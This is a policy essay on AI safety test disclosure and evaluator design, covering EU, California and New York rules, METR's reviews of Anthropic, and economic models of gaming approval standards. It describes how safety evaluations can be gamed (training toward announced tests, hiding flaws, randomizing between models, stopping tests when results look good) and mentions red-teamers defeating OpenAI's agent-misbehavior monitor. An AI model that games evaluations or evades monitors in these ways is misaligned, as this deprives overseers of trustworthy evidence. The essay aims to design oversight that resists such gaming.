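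Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The AI Act also allows it to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For signatories, the EU rules therefore come fairly close to requiring both testing and full disclosure. The weak point is that the developer initially decides which results are "relevant".

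### California and New York

California's law is much less demanding. After the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, the legislature passed SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis called "a very light-touch approach". Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that builds an equally capable model with fewer operations can stay below the computing threshold. Each year from 2027, the state's technology department must advise on whether to update the definition of the models covered.

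The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing whether its models could cause a catastrophe, but it does not require any particular test. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under that framework and their results. The developer therefore sets its own duty to test, and a developer that promises fewer tests has less to disclose. The disclosure duty does not cover tests outside the framework.

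Existing policies show how much discretion this leaves developers. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of twelve developers' policies defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's and OpenAI's covered the danger of AI automating AI research, but Meta's covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Microsoft used qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while xAI relied heavily on numerical ones. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should reveal when a developer substantially weakens its framework, but the developer may decide that many of the small changes Zhu counted are not material.

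SB 53 offers some protection against selective summaries. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A developer that ran a test three times and reported only the pass might well violate this rule. But someone would have to find out, most likely the developer's own staff. The law bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on serious safety risks and tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

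A separate duty covers incidents, which the law defines narrowly. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, generally one in which someone died or was injured, or a catastrophic risk became reality. A cyberattack counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI's models, and that the state senator who wrote the law considers this a mistake. A model that deceives its developer can also count as an incident, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. The most alarming test results are therefore not incidents, and outsiders learn of them only through the published summaries.

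New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill would have required developers to describe their testing procedures in enough detail for a third party to check whether they had followed them. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, mostly copies California's duties, including the summaries of assessments and results. It requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and has no section protecting whistleblowers.

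The most important difference is that New York creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider additional reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to require a list of all tests without a new law. It is less clear whether the office could require developers to run tests, because the power concerns reporting and publication.

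| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use; signing is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Required tests | State-of-the-art tests of systemic risks, chosen by the developer | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Whatever the developer's framework promises |
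| Results to disclose | All those relevant to systemic risks | Summaries | Summaries |
| Who sees them | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public | The public |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

The American penalties are small for the companies they cover. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the main duties cover, earns $1 million in less than a day. If it expects the authorities to discover one hidden result in ten, its expected penalty for a single violation in California is at most $100,000. New York's original bill had penalties ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European maximum is at least eleven days' revenue. Bad publicity may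 deter developers more than any of these fines, but only if someone discovers the violation.

Supporters of the state laws have a reasonable argument for not prescribing tests. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar law in Illinois, considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether regulation centered on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risks at all.

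The EU's approach shows that a law can require state-of-the-art testing without naming a specific test that would soon be out of date. Under SB 53, policymakers get only the evidence that developers decide to gather, which matters if they want to base later rules on that evidence.

### Who should see the results?

Because some results are dangerous to publish, California and New York let developers black out parts of their public documents to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or their own trade secrets. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

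However, neither law requires the developer to send that original to the state, even though a regulator that can keep secrets could safely receive it. Unless somebody asks for it, a result that is too dangerous to publish may therefore never reach an official.

California and New York already have a confidential channel for one kind of evidence. Large developers must send each state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models the developers use internally, by default every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule on its own in California, but needs the state's agreement in New York. Both laws exempt these summaries from public records requests. The states could use the same channel to collect full test results and unredacted versions of public reports.

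Confidentiality might also make developers more willing to test, depending on what they fear. In Herresthal's model, the developer stops testing because the regulator might withdraw the product, so hiding the results from everyone else would not help. That fear is realistic in the EU, where the Commission can order a recall, and the Code's duty to test addresses it better than confidentiality would. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the states no power to withdraw a model because of a bad test result. Under these laws, developers have more to fear from journalists, customers, competitors and people who might sue them, and a confidential report would protect them from most of these.

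Disclosure to a regulator alone has drawbacks too. Outside researchers can't find mistakes in results they never see, and the public can't tell whether the regulator ignored a warning. An agency with few technical staff might not understand what it receives. California's annual public incident reports, due from 2027, will contain only anonymized and combined information, so readers won't learn which developer was responsible.

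A mandate could instead require the developer to publish the complete list of its tests, with the date and number of runs for each, and to send the results and sensitive details to the regulator. Few test names would help anyone build a weapon, and the developer could replace those that might with a general description. Outsiders would then know how many results existed and could ask about any missing from the model report, and the developer could no longer pretend that it had never run those tests.

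## What changes when the evaluator chooses the tests?

A developer that must disclose every result still decides which tests to run. Under the European and American rules, the developer also picks the tasks, the elicitation methods and often the pass mark. An outside evaluator can make those choices instead, or it can choose which of the developer's claims to check. It will rarely have time to check everything, so its effectiveness depends largely on how much a few checks can accomplish.

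### Checking one claim out of many

Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein answered a simple version of this question in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004). In their model, a speaker wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check only one of them. The listener sets a rule that determines, for each thing the speaker might say, which fact it will check and when it will accept. The best rule leads to the fewest mistakes.

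Suppose a model has two safety scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator wants to approve it if they add up to at least 1. An evaluator that ignores the developer, checks one score and approves if it is at least 0.5 makes a mistake 25% of the time. Under the best rule, the developer chooses which score the evaluator checks, and the evaluator approves if that score is at least 2/3. This reduces mistakes to 17%. The developer knows where its model is strong, and the evaluator can use that knowledge if it sets a higher pass mark. For a similar reason, the best three of ten grades were more informative than three random ones.

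Letting the developer choose the tests works badly when a single weakness makes a model unsafe. Suppose a model is safe only if it is sound in all ten areas of risk, and the evaluator has time to check three. If the developer chooses the areas, a model with three weak areas always passes. If the evaluator picks three at random, the same model passes with probability 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or 29%. Random choice also helps when the developer has a very large pool of results. In the earlier example with four grades, the best three of fifty results had an informativeness of 0.24, whereas three drawn at random by the evaluator would have an informativeness of 0.70.

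To draw at random from the developer's tests, the evaluator needs a complete list of them. It does not need the power to make binding promises. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a listener can follow the best rule without committing to it in advance, because it has no reason to break the rule after hearing the speaker. This helps AI evaluators, many of which have no formal authority.

In this model, the speaker cannot change the facts, but an AI developer that knows which areas the evaluator will check can change them by training its AI system for those areas and neglecting the rest.

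### Tests the developer cannot prepare for

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference, analyzes a developer that trains toward the test. Many tasks matter to society, some more than others. The evaluator knows only some of them, and the developer may know some that the evaluator does not. The evaluator first publishes how it will choose tasks and calculate a score. The developer then trains a model, which cannot be equally good at everything. Finally, the evaluator runs the test, and the developer's payoff is the score. The evaluator wants the model to do well on all the tasks that matter, including those the evaluator has never thought of.

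If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of test tasks and leaves some tasks out, no scoring rule can guarantee the best outcome, because the developer optimizes for the listed tasks and the model may be poor at the others. This problem remains even if no test questions leak into the training data, since the developer can make the model truly good at every listed task and still neglect the rest.

The evaluator can do better by drawing a single task at random from a set it keeps secret. The developer then trains for the average of the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will also prepare for tasks the evaluator does not have.

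Suppose four areas of safety are equally important, but the evaluator has tests for only two. The developer divides a fixed amount of effort among the areas, and its score in each is the square root of the share of effort it spends there.

| What the developer expects | Effort in each area the evaluator can test | Effort in each other area | Average score across all four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
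| A published test of two areas | 50% | 0% | 0.35 |
| One random task, with a 40% chance for each area the evaluator can test and 10% for each other area | 47% | 3% | 0.43 |
| One random task, equally likely to come from any area | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the developer spends half its effort on areas the evaluator could not have tested, and the average score is as high as it can be.

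Truong and colleagues prove that the loss from a random draw is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and society's priorities. B is the largest difference that any two models could show on one task. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the developer's beliefs into society's priorities. In the middle row of the table, the distance is 0.30, so the limit on the loss is 4 × 1 × 0.30 = 1.2. This limit can be very loose, since the actual loss in that row is 0.07 and no loss can exceed 1 when scores run from 0 to 1. The limit does guarantee that the loss disappears as the developer's beliefs approach society's priorities, but it is hard to measure what a developer believes about a secret test.

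The same idea applies to approval. Suppose that half of all models are unsafe, and that an unsafe model has flaws in ten areas, two of which the developer can cover up by narrow training. If the evaluator announces which two areas it will test, every unsafe model passes and the regulator learns nothing. If the evaluator instead picks two areas at random after training has finished, an unsafe model has only a 1 in 45 chance of being tested on the two that the developer covered up, and otherwise fails. A model that passes is then 98% likely to be safe. If the developer can cover up five areas, that figure falls to 82%, only just above the approval threshold.

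A random draw does not solve weak elicitation. Truong and colleagues assume that a test measures how well the model really performs on a task. If the evaluator chose the tasks but the developer ran them, the developer could make too little effort to draw out dangerous abilities, whichever tasks came up. The evaluator therefore needs to control the elicitation as well.

### Noise and leakage

A score from one random task is noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, a single score typically misses the model's true average by about 0.3, while an average of 36 scores misses by about 0.05. But in repeated testing, the developer sees the tasks that the evaluator drew in each round and learns what kind to expect. It can then specialize in that kind, as if the evaluator had published the list.

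Truong and colleagues show that the limit on the loss grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks the developer has seen and *F* is the number of tasks that matter. If *F* is 400, the fraction is 10/410, or about 2%, after ten rounds with one task each, but 320/720, or about 44%, after ten rounds with 32 tasks each.

The evaluator can counter this by looking for its own blind spots and adding tasks to cover them. Truong and colleagues suggest learning from incidents that existing tests failed to predict, and from audits of which languages or kinds of reasoning the tests neglect. If the evaluator replaces a share ρ of its test distribution each round, what the developer learned earlier gradually loses its value. The evaluator can then afford to use more tasks per round. Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for the best number,

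k = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of scores between tasks. With σ = 0.3, *F* = 400 and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives two tasks per round.

No safety regulator should rely on two tasks. The formula gives such a low number because it treats one unit of noise, measured as variance, and one unit of lost performance as equally harmful. An evaluator that considered noise ten times as harmful would use about seven tasks. The formula is more useful for showing what the choice depends on. The faster an evaluator updates its tests, the more of them it can reveal.

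Truong and colleagues also simulated the game, using the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They estimated eight underlying skills from these answers and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew of only four of the skills and 90 of the tasks. When it published a fixed set of tasks, overall performance stayed well below the best possible, no matter how many tasks the set included. When it instead drew tasks at random, a developer that knew of most skills and had enough tasks to train on came close to the best possible performance.

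In a repeated version with 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated its tests, and it grew faster the more tasks the evaluator used per round. If the evaluator updated its tests, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from using many tasks and updating slowly, as Truong and colleagues note many public benchmarks do. The experiment used real questions but simulated developers, so it is a check on the reasoning and not evidence of how AI companies respond to secret tests.

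An evaluator might avoid part of the trade-off by using hundreds of secret tasks and publishing only the total score. That would reduce noise without revealing any tasks to the developer, provided the developer could not record them when the evaluator ran the model. But the developer would learn little about what to fix, and outsiders could not check whether the tasks were any good. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

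### METR's work at Anthropic

So far, evaluators have had more say over which questions to ask than over which tests exist. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to letting the evaluator choose the tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. Six people have this access, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

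These terms are a real improvement. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review begun under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact anything. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a developer has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed, so favorable ones are less convincing.

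METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It controlled its own methods and conclusions but, as Brinsa notes, neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. The assessment was closer to Glazer and Rubinstein's model than to Truong and colleagues', because METR mostly checked claims against Anthropic's existing records.

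Anthropic stated in the public version of its August risk report that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. METR checked this against figures in the private version and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model developer crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A statement that groups 1.97 with 1.2 resembles the coarse pass/fail tests that suit a developer near a threshold. The wording need not have been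 strategic, and Anthropic itself gave METR the figures.

METR then made its own estimate, and most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models to the analysis gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

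In the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10, it reported in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones. METR's findings may have influenced these disclosures, but a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to warn investors.

### Redactions, scope and timing

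The benchmark results alone would support a wide range of conclusions. METR based its firmer judgment partly on other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR said that readers therefore had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Redaction is also a disclosure choice, but this agreement at least made it visible. METR had the right to report that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In Dye's terms, readers knew that the missing evidence existed, so Anthropic could not benefit from doubt about whether it did.

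It is less clear what readers should infer from the redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is implying that the full case for rapid acceleration is stronger than the public one, and regrets that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that outsiders would find the assessment harder to verify, but defended the redactions as a way to keep commercial secrets from competitors.

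That reason is plausible, but we can't infer from it whether the hidden evidence is reassuring. Evidence of a method that greatly speeds up research would be both useful to rivals and alarming to the public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

The developer can also influence an evaluation through its scope. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A reader could easily assume that METR had approved the omission.

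A right to delay publication may be nearly as valuable to a developer as a right to redact, even if the delay lasts only a few months. METR's review of the August report appeared in November. If models were improving twice as fast as before, those three months brought about as much progress as six months at the old rate. Brinsa points out that before outsiders know a model exists, it can already be helping to build its successor.

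### Other evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI made similar agreements, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Arrangement | Scope | What the developer can hold back |
|---|---|---|
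| METR's October review at Anthropic | One section of an internal report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | METR's choice, but Anthropic could decline requests | Any non-public information, though METR could report that it was missing |
| Anthropic's new terms for METR | Employee-like access | Narrow redactions only |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Agreed in advance | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

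Much depends on how the companies interpret these words. "Narrow" redactions could still remove the most important evidence if it were also the most sensitive.

Evaluators can also compare companies by asking them all for the same thing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. If taking part became normal, a company that refused would look as if it had something to hide, which is how unraveling is supposed to work. Evaluators can infer much less from a refusal while such exercises are still pilots.

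Evaluators sometimes design the tests themselves. METR's *Updates* describe a three-week exercise in which an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehavior by its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year, with a similar result. In both cases the company knew an attack was coming but did not choose its form.

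The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the most experience designing its own tests. It chooses which systems to examine and which risks to look for, and it can use national security information that private evaluators lack. It also runs its own elicitation, which removes another of the developer's choices. On December 1, 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. It said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models' hacking abilities as "Critical", so in this case the developer had not understated the danger.

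### Official powers to test models

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, but in the EU that consent is no longer always necessary. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer that refuses access.

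This power could change a developer's behavior even if the Commission seldom used it. In the example with ten areas of risk, an official test of two random areas would catch 98% of the unsafe models it examined. If the Commission tested one model in five, a developer that covered up flaws would face a nearly 20% chance of being caught. A penalty of more than about five times the developer's expected gain would then deter it. Fines are capped at a share of revenue, but the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which could cost the developer far more.

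The United States has a formally weaker arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could access top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. A developer that expects such measures may not feel free to refuse access.

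Thirty days is enough for automated tests and for tests with manual elicitation, which UK AISI says it can complete in one to two weeks. UK AISI's most thorough tests can take several weeks, and METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks.

According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government was refusing in November to release details of the framework. The argument for secret tests does not justify this refusal, because in the model by Truong and colleagues, the evaluator publishes how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, and hides only the tasks. Without those details, developers cannot prepare broadly for what the government is looking for, and the public cannot tell whether the tests are demanding.

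### Cost, skill and independence

Finding enough skilled people would probably be a bigger obstacle to large-scale outside testing than money. METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's work and covered one question at one company. A regulator that wanted equally thorough answers about ten risks at ten companies twice a year would need about a hundred full-time staff. Employing them would cost little compared with what developers spend on a new model, and METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. New tests also take time to set up. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds each year.

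Cotra (2026) raises a more basic doubt about what evaluators can check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the evidence should be public because standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments.

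An evaluator can combine secrecy with publication by keeping its next set of tasks secret and publishing the old ones, with the results, once it has replaced them. Truong and colleagues' results suggest that this is safe if the evaluator replaces its tasks quickly and looks for areas it has missed. If it only writes new questions of the same kind, developers will still learn what it never tests. Publishing old tasks is harder where they could help someone build a weapon.

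Outside access also creates security risks. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses. This risk is a good reason to have evaluators work on the company's own systems, so they need to take fewer secrets away.

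The most persistent objection is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic's stated criteria for independence exclude evaluators that own shares in the company. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of leading ones, but these companies give it large amounts of free AI services, which it uses. Its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

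Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company can depend on it for access, and may fear that it won't be invited back if it publishes a harsh review. METR criticized Anthropic's reports in May and November 2026, and in between Anthropic gave it more access. This is encouraging, but Anthropic had chosen to admit evaluators. Companies that would punish criticism may never let an evaluator in, so the published record probably makes voluntary arrangements look more robust than they are.

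A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because a developer could not shut out an evaluator for an unwelcome finding. A public body could also assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund. Evaluators would still need some cooperation from the developer, since they depend on its staff to explain internal records. But if staff refused, someone with the power to act on the refusal would see it.

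## Can approval standards make weak applications unprofitable?

The remedies so far aim to give the regulator more information. A regulator that controls market entry can also influence which developers apply, because a developer that expects its model to fail may decide applying isn't worth the cost. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) works out how strict the standard must be to have this effect. In the paper's setup, the applicant knows whether its product is good but the regulator does not, and the applicant pays for a trial that determines approval.

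### Cost divided by profit

Suppose a drug company can pay $10 million for a trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80%. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. With twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Lowering an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 0.5% makes the application unprofitable again.

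In general, a developer that knows its model is unsafe will apply if the false-pass rate times the profit exceeds the cost of applying. To deter it, the regulator must keep the false-pass rate below the cost divided by the profit.

AI tests are often cheap, so the false-pass rate must be very low to make applying with an unsafe model unprofitable. If applying costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the rate must stay below 0.1%. Under the 5% standard common in science, a developer with an unsafe model would gain $49 million on average by applying.

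Even drug regulation may not always be strict enough to make weak applications unprofitable. Bates and colleagues reduce the practice of the FDA, the US drug regulator, to three simplified standards and assume that the trials cost $50 million in total. The last three columns show a company's average gain or loss from submitting a placebo.

| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
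|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The third standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial succeeded and another failed. The figures also leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs. But if applying for approval of an AI model cost $1 million and approval was worth $10 billion, submitting an unsafe model would be profitable even under the strictest of the three standards.

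Cheap tests also make a strict standard easier for safe models to meet. In the running example, unsafe models pass a single test 20% of the time and safe ones 90%. If the regulator instead requires at least 11 passes in 20 runs, only 0.06% of unsafe models meet the standard, but almost all safe ones do. This works only if the runs are independent.

As with preregistration, private trials would defeat this remedy, because a developer could wait to apply until it knew that it would pass.

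### Payoffs tied to the evidence

A regulator could grant a license that caps the developer's profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence, instead of choosing between full approval and refusal. Bates and colleagues set the cap with an e-value, a nonnegative score for the evidence that a model is safe. Unsafe models score at most 1 on average.

In the running example, a pass is 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so it scores 4.5. A fail is one eighth as likely, so it scores 0.125. The average score is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 for an unsafe model and about 4.06 for a safe one. Suppose the developer pays $1 million to apply and may then earn up to $1 million times the model's score. With an unsafe model, it can earn back, on average, no more than it paid.

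Scores from independent tests multiply, so five passes in a row score about 1,845 and allow a profit of $1.8 billion. An unsafe model passes all five so rarely that its average license is still $1 million. If the market would yield only $1 billion, the part of the license above that is worthless, and the developer of an unsafe model loses money on average. A safe model's license typically triples with each test, so about six tests raise it to $1 billion.

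A regulator that doesn't know how profitable a model would be can let the developer propose any license under which an unsafe model would earn, on average, no more than the cost of applying. Bates and colleagues show that a developer with a good product will choose a license that lets it earn its full market profit if it passes and nothing if it fails. If applying costs $1 million, a developer must accept a false-pass rate of 0.1% to be allowed to earn $1 billion, and 0.01% to be allowed $10 billion. A developer that understated its profit would get a lower cap on its earnings.

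They also prove that only licenses of this kind protect a regulator that has no idea how common bad products are. If almost every potential applicant has a bad product, any standard that makes bad applications profitable will do more harm than good.

A profit cap is hard to apply to AI. The FDA does not cap drug companies' profits, and an AI regulator would need new powers to limit a model's revenue or number of users. A developer can also benefit from a model without selling it, for instance by using it to speed up its own research.

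### When a standard is too strict

A strict standard can also keep good products off the market, because their makers might not risk the cost of applying. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a regulator that wants to avoid both approving bad products and missing good ones. In its model, applicants know how good their products are and choose how large a trial to run.

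Hossain and colleagues find a critical standard at which an applicant whose product is exactly as good as existing ones would break even. Under any stricter standard, nobody with a worse product applies, so tightening it further prevents no false approvals and only loses good products. The best standard is therefore never stricter than the critical one, and may be looser if the regulator is willing to accept some bad products to get more good ones. The critical false-pass rate is again cost divided by revenue, using the cost of the smallest trial the regulator allows.

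Hossain and colleagues prove that loosening the standard reduces the number of good products lost, counting both those that are rejected and those whose makers never apply. But it can raise the failure rate among good applicants, because it attracts products that are only slightly better than existing ones. A regulator that looked only at applicants might therefore wrongly conclude that the looser standard was losing more good products.

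Hossain and colleagues compare their model with public figures for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. For a product with around the median revenue in its group, the critical standard is close to 5%, a threshold the FDA commonly uses. A cancer drug, for example, typically has fixed costs of about $650 million and may earn $10–15 billion over its lifetime. If it earns only $5 billion, the critical standard is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% standard may keep out some less profitable drugs that work.

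This match is only rough evidence for the model. Costs and revenues vary widely within each group, and the FDA usually expects two successful trials, which is much stricter than requiring one at the 5% level.

Hossain and colleagues reach a much looser standard than Bates and colleagues partly because they count the cost of developing the drug as well as the cost of the trials. For AI, it is usually right to exclude development costs. A developer cannot know whether a model is safe before training it, and by the time the developer applies for approval, it has already spent the training money, so only the remaining costs can deter it from applying.

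### Results that arrive over time

A developer that can keep testing can also beat an ordinary standard by checking the results after every run and stopping as soon as they are significant at the 5% level. Even an unsafe model will eventually pass this way.

Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts that prevent this. The developer pays once to enter and may stop at any time. The regulator uses a running score called an e-process, which for an unsafe model averages at most 1 under any stopping rule. Chugg and colleagues prove that if the developer gets its whole reward at the end, only rewards based on such scores deter all unsafe applicants.

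Rewards along the way are harder to design, because the regulator can't take back what a developer has already earned if later results are worse. One solution is to pay for milestones. An unsafe model has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a score of 100, so a $50 million reward at that point pays its developer at most $0.5 million on average. The chance of reaching 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, so a $500 million reward there also pays at most $0.5 million on average. A regulator that charges $1 million to enter can therefore offer both rewards without making an unsafe application profitable. For AI, the reward at each milestone could be permission for a wider release.

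Late milestones are less attractive to developers in a hurry. In one simulation, Chugg and colleagues compare simple testing strategies with the best possible one. When the developer loses little by waiting, the simple strategies earn at least 98% as much as the best one. When each round of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10% and most of the reward comes late, one of them earns only 63% as much. AI products soon go out of date, so a regulator that wants developers with safe models to take part should offer some of the reward early.

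The score must include every result. If a developer could leave out its failures, only its passes would be multiplied together, and five passes chosen from a large number of runs would earn it the $1.8 billion license. The regulator could treat each missing result as a failure, as Kasy and Spiess recommend for registered tests.

### Requirements that developers can game by randomizing

Some safety requirements cannot be enforced perfectly in this way. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that sees only how an AI service performs on a sample of tasks. Enforcement is perfect if every developer whose service fails the requirement stays out and every developer whose service meets it can profit by entering. They prove that this is possible if and only if every random mixture of failing services also fails, and a technical condition about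 borderline cases holds.

A limit on an average satisfies the condition. If two models each give harmful answers to more than 1% of requests, a service that picks between them at random does too.

A checklist of minimum test scores usually does not make weak applications unprofitable. Suppose the regulator requires a score above 85 on each of two tests. One model scores 100 and 80, and another scores 80 and 100, so both fail. A developer that sends each request to one of them at random averages 90 on both tests and passes, without improving either model.

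Singh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three prohibited patterns of results. Each pattern gives the probabilities of three possible outcomes.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prohibited pattern | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Second prohibited pattern | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Third prohibited pattern | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Equal mixture of all three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

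If a regulator checks only whether results match one of three prohibited patterns, then with enough data it will conclude that a mixture of the patterns matches none of them and grant a license. The regulator can prevent this by also prohibiting every mixture of the three.

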